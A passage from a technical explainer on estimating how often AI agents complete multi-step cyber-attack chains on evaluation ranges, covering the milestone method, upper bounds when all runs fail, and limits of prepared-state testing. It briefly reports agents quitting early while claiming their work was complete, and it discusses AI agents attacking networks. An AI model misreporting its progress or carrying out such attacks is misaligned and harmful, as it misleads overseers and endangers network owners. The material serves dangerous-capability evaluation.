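If every run starts at step 1 and none is censored, multiplying the success rates for each step only gives the share of runs that completed the chain, which evaluators can count directly. Multiplying helps when evaluators have extra data on some steps, for example from censored runs, other agents or runs that start partway along the chain.

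### How errors in 32 rates combine

An agent that passes each of 32 steps 96.3% of the time completes 30% of its runs. If the estimated pass rate for every step is one percentage point too high, the predicted completion rate is 42%. If every estimate is one point too low, it is 21%. Independent errors of one point matter much less because they mostly cancel, leaving an error of about two points in the predicted completion rate.

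Random errors still matter when there are few runs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the same terms as Greenwood's formula, but its pass rates come from separate sets of runs. The relative variance of the product of the pass rates is roughly the sum of (1 − p(j)) / (m(j) × p(j)) over all steps, where p(j) is the pass rate for step j and m(j) is the number of runs that attempt it.

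With ten attempts at each of the 32 steps, the standard error is about 35% of the estimate, or 11 percentage points for an agent that finishes 30% of its runs. When every step gets the same number of attempts, one step with a 50% pass rate adds as much variance to the estimate as 26 steps with a 96.3% pass rate. If an attempt takes the same resources at every step, the estimate is most precise when the hard step gets about five times as many attempts as each easy one.

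### Predicting completion from the mean

The crudest way to predict completion is to assume that every step has the same hazard and choose the hazard that gives the published mean. If the pass rate at each step is p, or one minus the hazard, the mean number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p³², and the chance of finishing all 32 is p³². A mean of 16 steps requires a hazard of 4.7%, which implies that 22% of runs finish.

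The table compares this prediction with the results that AISI and UK AISI / CAISI published for The Last Ones. The last row is based on the assumption that the mean of 28.5 steps covers the two models that finished most often.

| Model | Mean steps | Predicted completion | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 8% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
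| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

No single row is enough to reject a constant hazard. An agent that finishes 22% of its runs has a 9% chance of finishing none of ten, and one that finishes 46% has a 24% chance of finishing three or fewer. The predictions are also uncertain, because the mean of ten runs has a standard error of about 3.6 steps at Opus 4.6's level. Lowering or raising the mean by that much changes the prediction from 22% to 11% or 35%. Ten runs can rule out a very large error, such as a true rate of 80% for the April version of Mythos Preview, but they can't distinguish 46% from 30%.

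All five predictions are too high, though. Together they imply about 26 complete runs out of 60, but there were 17. If the predictions were correct, a shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Fewer runs ended early than a constant hazard predicts, and more ended later. With a constant hazard, Mythos Preview's unfinished runs would have averaged 13 steps, but they averaged about 18. Opus 4.6's would have averaged 12, but they averaged 16. The later steps may be harder, or runs may reach them with too few tokens left.

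When evaluators know how many runs finished, they can better estimate a constant hazard by dividing the number of runs that stopped before completing the chain by the total number of steps attempted. For Opus 4.6, ten runs stopped early in 170 attempted steps, a hazard of 5.9%, which implies a completion rate of 14%. For Mythos Preview, seven runs stopped early in 227 attempted steps, which implies a completion rate of 37%. These estimates are closer to the observed completion rates partly because the calculation already uses the number of runs that finished.

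### Steps that no run has reached

If no run has attempted step 25, the likelihood contains no factor for that step. Pass rates of 1% and 99% fit the data equally well, and more runs that end at step 16 won't change this. Any estimate of the chance of completing the chain then depends on information from elsewhere.

One source is other agents' results, applied through the ability model. The estimate can be wrong when a step is unusually hard for one agent, as step 6 was for agent B.

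Progress through the chain can also be measured in human working time. Suppose an attack takes a human 20 hours, and 40% of an agent's runs get past the point a human reaches after 12. If the hazard per human hour is constant, 22% of runs would finish. Under a Weibull curve, 29% would finish if the hazard falls (shape 0.6) and 13% if it rises (shape 1.6). AISI has published a human time for the whole of The Last Ones but not for its steps, so outsiders can't do this calculation for real runs.

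The most direct way to get data on the missing steps is to start runs at them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. The correct position before every move is known, so the researchers could estimate the success rate per move from a random sample of moves. The error rate stayed stable as they added disks. A random sample works there because every move is the same kind of problem. The steps of an attack differ, so evaluators would have to test each one or group similar steps.

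### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a general version of this experiment in 2024. The milestone method divides a task into ordered milestones and starts a set of runs at each, as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones. Multiplying the success rates gives the estimated chance of completing the task:

P(complete) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | M(n − 1))

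For The Last Ones, AISI's nine milestones would require eight prepared states in addition to the normal start.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that the idea resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance of failures that ordinary simulation would almost never produce. Subset simulation represents a rare event as the last in a series of nested events, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened (*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, 2015). For example, ten heads in a row has a probability of about one in 1,000, but each extra head has a probability of one half.

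Subset simulation draws its starting points from the situations that can follow each earlier event, in proportion to how likely each situation is. The milestone method can start from an expert's solution, as in Phuong et al., or from a randomly chosen run that passed the previous milestone, as in Højmark et al.

The choice of starting state can change the estimate considerably. Suppose that half of the runs reaching a step have a tidy record and pass it 90% of the time, while the other half have a cluttered record and pass it 30% of the time. The true pass rate is 60%, but starting from a tidy state prepared by an expert would give an estimate of 90%. Starting from saved runs preserves the mixture if there are enough of them. With only three, the standard error is at least 17 points, however many times the evaluators continue each one.

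Højmark and colleagues prove that the product has no more variance than the success rate of full runs if the number of attempts at each milestone equals the number of full runs. But this can require many more step attempts than the full runs do, because most full runs of a hard task end early. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of step attempts. For a chain of 32 equally hard steps, 100 full runs estimate a completion rate of 30% with a standard error of 4.6 points. Spreading the same number of step attempts evenly over the chain reduces the standard error only to 4.3 points. The method is most useful for agents that rarely finish. At a completion rate of 1%, it halves the standard error from 1.0 point to 0.5.

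Starting runs from saved states can also make the least certain part of an existing curve more precise. Agent A had only three attempts at step 7 and two at step 8. Suppose evaluators start 20 more runs at step 7 this way, and 12 of them finish the chain. The estimated chance of completing the whole chain is then the chance of reaching step 7 times the share of these runs that finish, or 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.25. The standard error falls from 0.16 to 0.11, but the real error would be larger because all 20 runs would start from states saved in the same three earlier runs.

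### Tests of the milestone method

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark. The tasks involved command-line work, Python, logic and mathematics, and were chosen so that each part depended on the one before. The agents used GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo for easier tasks. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

The method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents were reaching the right answer in ways the milestones didn't allow for.

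The models are now old, but the same problem can arise with newer ones on an attack chain if the network has other routes to the goal. An agent that uses a misconfigured router to skip three milestones still takes over the network, but the product is calculated as if all three were required. A more capable agent may find more of these routes, so the underestimate could grow.

Phuong and colleagues had a second method for milestones that an agent never passed. An expert looks through several possible next actions, starting with the model's most likely one, and picks the first that would make progress. If this is number i on the list, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the estimate halves even when the model's first choice is right. An agent whose first choice was right all 32 times would get an estimate of about one in four billion. Højmark and colleagues found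 that these estimates correlated only weakly with the true success rates.

Later research on software tasks suggests that prepared states can also make agents look too capable. *ChainSWE* (Peng et al., 2026) gave agents 304 bugs to fix, arranged in 100 chains. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting each from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Accuracy fell for all 21 combinations of model and configuration. In the basic set-up, agents failed to fix 663 bugs that came later in a chain, but they fixed 318 of these when starting from correct code.

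*SWE-Milestone* (2026) also compared separate tasks with one continuous project. Peng and colleagues reported scores of roughly 80% or higher on separate milestones, but a best score of 38% on the continuous project.

These gaps probably overstate the error for an attack chain. In ChainSWE, an agent carries on after failing to fix a bug, so some later bugs start from code that is already wrong. An attack run reaches a step only after passing the earlier ones, so the agent has obtained what those steps required, though the run's record may still be cluttered or misleading.

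Neither benchmark tests the product directly. Peng and colleagues propose that evaluators calculate it before any full runs, then publish the horizon residual, which is the logarithm of predicted completion divided by observed completion. An agent that passes each of four stages 80% of the time should finish 41% of its runs. If it finishes only 10%, the residual is log(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. The residual is the sum of the same comparison made at each stage, so evaluators can also see where the difference appears. Peng and colleagues found no published study that carries out their whole procedure.

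On a cyber range, several differences between prepared and full runs could produce a residual:

- **Extra information.** A state that contains only the passwords needed for the next step reveals which of the agent's many findings matter. This raises the pass rate.
- **Extra tokens.** A run that starts at step 20 with 100 million tokens has far more to spend than one that used 80 million getting there. Evaluators can correct for this by recording the tokens used on each step and applying a single budget to the whole chain.
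- **Lasting differences between runs.** Suppose that half of an agent's runs misunderstand the task at the start and always fail, while the others always succeed. With two milestones, fresh runs pass each one half the time, so the product is 25%, but 50% of full runs finish.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show why matching average pass rates is not enough to put a limit on risk. The paper's limits assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run. The prepared runs don't test this "transport assumption", but full runs can partly check it at the milestones they reach.

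### Forecasts for larger budgets

AISI says in *More compute, more capability* that it is developing methods to predict the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. Across AISI's single challenges, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the simplest forecast assumes that further doublings will add the same amount.

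That pattern comes from averaging many tasks, some of which need far more tokens than others, and the completion rate of a single chain doesn't follow it. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a line fitted to completion rates below that budget would predict zero at every budget. A statistical model of how runs move from step to step can give a better forecast, as long as some runs have attempted every step.

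A straight line can also overestimate progress. Liu and colleagues measured agents' progress from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on a rating scale where independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving, but the gain per tenfold increase peaked and then declined. At large budgets, continuing the same run no longer worked better than making fresh attempts.

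A larger budget also can't help a run that stops before using its existing budget. In the AutoLab runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 66% ended because the agent stopped, typically after using about a third of its time. In 87% of the recorded final messages from these runs, the agent claimed the work was complete. Yet comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. Restarting agents when they quit raised the average score by 4.4 points within the same time limit. A forecast for an attack chain should therefore specify whether someone will restart the agent, since that may matter more than extra tokens.

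Long runs are also harder to predict because the software has to condense the agent's record. Peng and colleagues cite a set of 20 large software projects on which none of the 71 runs with a condensed record succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Condensing may have harmed those runs, or runs that were already failing may have lasted long enough to need it. Either way, results from short runs are little help in predicting what happens after the record is condensed.

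Early progress in a single run also appears to be a poor guide to later progress. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked models to predict the later scores of AI research agents from the first 5% to 20% of each agent's budget. On 47 tasks, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay the same. The models tended to predict gains that did not happen, because scores rose in occasional jumps with long flat stretches between them.

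Several runs of the same task were more informative. They helped the forecasters rank tasks by their remaining room for improvement, and agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. For a cyber range, this favours running several agents to a moderate budget before deciding which runs to extend, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how many will finish.

### Forecasts for the next model

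A forecast for a future model needs a trend in ability as well as the difficulty of each step. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* used release dates to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. The researchers chose this method after comparing six on past results from 38 models.

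The researchers predicted that agents with basic tools and prompts would score 55% on the puzzle benchmark Cybench in January 2026, and that optimised agents would score 66%. They expected optimised agents to reach 90% in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Cybench was already too easy for Anthropic's purposes by June 2026, which suggests that progress was faster than the central forecast. The researchers had warned that their method didn't account for agents making better use of extra computation.

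In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its single challenges was doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Leaving out any one earlier model would have given a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model therefore determined the trend, but this stability did not show that the next model would follow it.

Errors in estimated ability have a large effect on the predicted chance of completing a long chain. On the scale that UK AISI / CAISI use, a difference of 400 points changes the odds of solving a task tenfold. If the same scale applies to each step of The Last Ones, then for an agent with a constant hazard of 4.7% per step, gaining 100 points would raise the completion rate from 22% to 42%, and losing 100 points would reduce it to 7%.

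Ability on short tasks may also be the wrong measure. A forecast based on single challenges would have predicted that GLM-5.2 would complete about 16 steps of The Last Ones, the same as Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.2 averaged 11. According to AISI, it only got as far as the older Opus 4.5. A forecast based on GLM-5.2's first few steps on the range would also have been too high.

### Testing a forecast on past models

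A backtest shows how well a method would have predicted results that are now known. For The Last Ones, a natural cut-off is the start of April 2026, just before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's April chart includes 40 runs of up to 100 million tokens by six earlier models. None of those runs finished, so there may be very little data on the late steps.

Evaluators would fit the step difficulties and the trend in ability to those runs alone. Before looking at later results, they would fix the priors, how to treat runs that used up their budget, and how to score the forecasts. They would then use the fitted model to give the probability that each later AI model finishes zero, one, and so on up to ten of ten runs. They would need to score forecasts from release dates, from short challenges and from a new AI model's first few milestones separately, because these use different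 amounts of information about the new model.

AISI hasn't published the individual runs, but its averages allow a rough trial. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged about 11 steps, assuming it got as far as GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16. The table shows two forecasts, which both assume that each model has the same hazard at every step and that this hazard falls by a constant percentage per month. One forecast uses hazards that match the means, and the other uses hazards calculated from endings per attempted step.

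| | Forecast from means | Forecast from endings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: mean steps | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| April: completion | 34% | 22% | 3 of 10 |
| July: mean steps | 23 | 19 | 28.5 |
| July: completion | 52% | 34% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Both forecasts underestimated how far the new models would get. The forecast from means was closer on completion, partly because it underestimated progress but overestimated how many runs would be complete for a given amount of progress, and these errors offset each other. The trial is weak evidence for either method because the trend depends on two models with 15 long runs between them, and the trial took place after the results were known.

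A proper backtest would need to compare the model with simple alternatives, such as the constant hazard and the assumption that the next model will do as well as the last one. It would also need results from many models, because one result can hardly distinguish a good forecast from a poor one. For example, three complete runs in ten are only 2.3 times as likely if the true completion rate is 30% as if it is 50%. Published counts can also change. The Decoder first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but AISI later reported three of ten.

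## What can be concluded when no run succeeds

Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 each attempted The Last Ones ten times without finishing. Their true completion rates could still be well above zero, but Greenwood's formula can't show how high they could be, for the same reason it failed for agent B.

There is an exact limit for this case. If an agent finishes a share p of its runs, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

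p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten runs all fail, the upper limit on the completion rate is 26% at 95% confidence, or 31% at 97.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for doctors, derives the same formula and a shortcut, 3/n, for when the number of observations n is more than 30. The table shows how many runs must all fail to rule out a given completion rate, and what they would cost at $85 for a full run of Opus 4.6.

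| Completion rate to exclude | Failed runs needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | $850 |
| 10% | 29 | $2,500 |
| 5% | 59 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $250,000 |

These limits are for a single run, but an attacker can make many. An agent with a completion rate of 26% has a 95% chance of finishing at least one of its next ten runs. To keep that chance below 1%, the completion rate has to be about 0.1%, and evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without a success to support a limit that low. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, also warn against reading the rule of three as a limit of three events in a future sample. At a rate of 26%, an agent would finish more than three of its next ten runs about a quarter of the time.

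The formula also requires independent runs. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gave an agent five new attempts at each of four tasks, with a limit of 60 calls. The agent had failed all five earlier attempts at each task with a limit of 30. None of the 20 new attempts first succeeded after call 30, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the chance of late success. But if all attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to four observations than 20, and the upper bound could be as high as 53%.

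One of the 20 attempts succeeded at call 17, well within the old limit, so five failures had not shown that the task was beyond the agent. Most of the others ended because the agent sent three invalid tool responses in a row. Those failures are weak evidence about whether it could have succeeded if software had corrected the format.

### What a failed attempt erases

The milestone method seems to give a much stronger result for the same effort, because evaluators multiply several small upper limits together when the agent fails every time at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet, and they worked out what it implies about an agent that can keep trying.

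In this model, an attempt is one try at one milestone, not a full run. A campaign is a series of up to B attempts to get through a chain of k milestones. The risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it must pass all k milestones in a row. If it passes each one with a small probability p, a given sequence of k attempts succeeds throughout with probability p^k. The sequence can begin at about B places, so

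P(complete) ≈ B × p^k

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so

P(complete) ≈ (B × p)^k / k!

The second approximation requires B × p to be small as well. With four milestones, a pass rate of 0.1% per milestone and 100 attempts in total, the chance of completion is about one in ten billion under full reset and four in a million if progress is kept. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under full reset and multiplies it by 16 if progress is kept.

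Many real tasks lie between these extremes. An agent may have checkpoints, so that a failure costs it only the progress made since the last one. If checkpoints divide the chain into a segments, the general limit is

P(complete) ≤ C(B − k + a, a) × p(1) × p(2) × … × p(k)

where C(x, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from x. Full reset has one segment, and keeping all progress makes every milestone its own segment.

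### Forty failures at four milestones

Phuong and colleagues reported in 2024 that two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results as a worked example, asking how many attempts a campaign could contain before its risk of completion might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

We first find the pass rates that the record can't rule out. If all four rates are p, the probability of forty failures is (1 − p)^40, which equals 2.5% when p is 8.8%. The rates could differ, but their product is largest when they are equal, at 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

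Under full reset, the general limit is (B − 3) times this product, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. This limit slightly overstates the risk because it counts some starting places that can't occur. For example, an agent that passes milestone 1 and then fails milestone 2 has used two attempts, and could not have begun a new sequence with the second. A computer-assisted proof covering every combination of pass rates allowed by the record showed that the risk stays below 1% up to 185 attempts. At 186, equal pass rates give a risk just above 1%.

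If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports only ten attempts. At a pass rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11. Even a single checkpoint halfway along the chain lowers the general limit from 169 attempts to 20.

The next table shows the number of attempts for other amounts of testing, with the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence. The full-reset figures come from the general limit.

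| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts allowed, full reset | Attempts allowed, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the tests from 10 to 20 per milestone multiplies the safe number of attempts by 14 under full reset, but slightly less than doubles it without full reset. With six milestones, evaluators who wrongly assume full reset would overstate the safe number by a factor of about 7,000.

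### How to spread the test attempts

When every milestone is a real obstacle, evaluators should test each one equally often. An untested milestone might have a pass rate of 100%, so it adds nothing to the limit. In the four-milestone case under full reset, skipping the last milestone and making 13 attempts at each of the other three would reduce the budget from 169 attempts to 16, with almost the same total amount of testing.

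Checkpoints can make some milestones almost irrelevant. Suppose there are four milestones, each with a pass rate of 1%, with a checkpoint after the third, and the agent has a budget of 10,000 attempts. It needs about 100 attempts to pass the last milestone but about a million to pass the first three in a row, so the last milestone is hardly an obstacle and nearly all the tests should go to the other three. If the budget were only 200 attempts, twice the average needed for the last milestone, that milestone should get about half as many tests as each of the others. These shares are exact only in the limit of large budgets and small risks, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that when the agent keeps all its progress, equal testing is optimal at any budget, apart from rounding.

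To conclude that the risk is at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts at four milestones, evaluators would need to observe about 1,200 failures under full reset, or 16 million if progress is kept. They also have to choose the milestones and the number of tests before seeing any results, or the stated confidence no longer holds.

Current agents rarely fail at every milestone on a cyber range. GLM-5.2 passed 11 steps of The Last Ones on average, so it would succeed in many attempts at the early milestones. Evaluators can still apply the limit to the milestones where an agent always fails, and assume it always passes the rest. But if the agent always fails at only one milestone and progress is kept, passing that milestone once completes the chain. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a pass in ten tries is at most 1% takes about 3,000 failures at that milestone, the same number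 as for full runs.

Two such milestones are not much better. With ten failures at each, pass rates of 17% are consistent with the record at 97.5% confidence, so an agent that gets a single try at each could still have a 2.8% chance of passing both. The record therefore can't support a 1% limit even for that agent.

### From prepared states to real use

The calculation is valid only if the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal. It also relies on the transport assumption that, whatever happened earlier in the campaign, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests. More tests from the same prepared states can't confirm this assumption.

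The assumption can fail if an agent learns from a failed attempt and does better on the next, or if a user gives it better software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models attack a live corporate network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end unaided. When the firm gave attack software to the model ranked 15th, that model matched the leader.

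A larger token budget can have a similar effect. AISI ran Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones 15 times with up to 10 million tokens. If all 15 runs failed, the upper limit on the completion rate is 18%. That limit applies only to runs of up to 10 million tokens, and no model has finished the range in a run that short.

Differences between campaigns, a form of frailty, can also invalidate the limit. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the agent interprets its instructions in a way that lets it pass everything, while in the others it always fails. Each test from a fresh prepared state then succeeds 8.8% of the time, and the chance that forty tests all fail is 2.5%, as in the worked case. The agent passes all four milestones in a row, with only four attempts, in 8.8% of campaigns, compared with 0.006% if the attempts within a campaign were independent.

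The transport assumption excludes this example because, in it, an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second. Without the assumption, testing milestones separately loses most of its advantage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) on failure-free tests of a system's components, which holds however the components depend on each other. The table shows this result applied to the forty failures, at 97.5% confidence.

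| Evidence | Assumption about milestones | Upper limit for one pass through the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failed full runs | None | 31% |
| 10 failures at each of 4 milestones | Any dependence between them | 9% |
| 10 failures at each of 4 milestones | Test pass rates are a cap after every history | 0.006% |

If milestone outcomes can depend on each other in any way, forty failed attempts at milestones provide about as much evidence as forty failed full runs. The reduction from 9% to 0.006% comes entirely from the assumption. Evaluators who rely on the lower figure need separate evidence for it, such as tests in which the agent continues after earlier failures with its own notes and the best available software.

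### Which rule fits a cyber range

An agent that fails at one step in a cyber range usually still has the passwords and access it gained earlier, so failure within a run is much closer to keeping progress than to a full reset. On AISI's first two ranges, which were undefended, a failed action did little more than use up tokens. Evaluators choose to start each new run from the beginning, but a real attacker doesn't have to start over.

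Access can even remain after the agent that gained it has stopped. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. RAND notes that this could happen in practice if an organisation only partly repairs its systems after an attack.

Defenders can move a network towards full reset by removing an intruder from every machine and changing every password. If they also fix the weakness the intruder used, the next attempt is harder than the first, and the limits above are too cautious. But if they miss a stolen password, the intruder has a checkpoint. A safety claim that relies on full reset should therefore include evidence that defenders detect and remove the agent, which tests on an undefended range can't provide.

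The rule matters even for a single run. Suppose evaluators give each attempt at a milestone 10 million tokens. Forty failed attempts use 400 million tokens and, if progress is kept, support a 1% upper limit on the completion rate for a campaign of ten attempts. Such a campaign uses 100 million tokens, AISI's usual budget for one run. Four failed full runs would also use 400 million tokens, but the completion rate could still be as high as 60%. If their assumptions hold, the milestone tests support a much lower limit for one run, but they don't support the same limit for an attacker who can make a second run and keep the progress from the first.

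The ten failed runs show that Opus 4.6 probably finishes The Last Ones in no more than 26% of runs when it has AISI's software and 100 million tokens. They don't show what it could do with better software, with more tokens or on a network with an easier route.

A model's failure to complete any run does not show that a later version will also fail. Between two checkpoints, Mythos Preview went from completing no runs of Cooling Tower to completing three in ten. If the earlier test also had ten runs, chance could explain the change (p = 0.21 on Fisher's exact test). AISI treats it as a sign that new checkpoints can change an assessment without a new model release. On Zero Energy, chance is not a plausible explanation for the change from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to GPT-6 Astra's success in every run.
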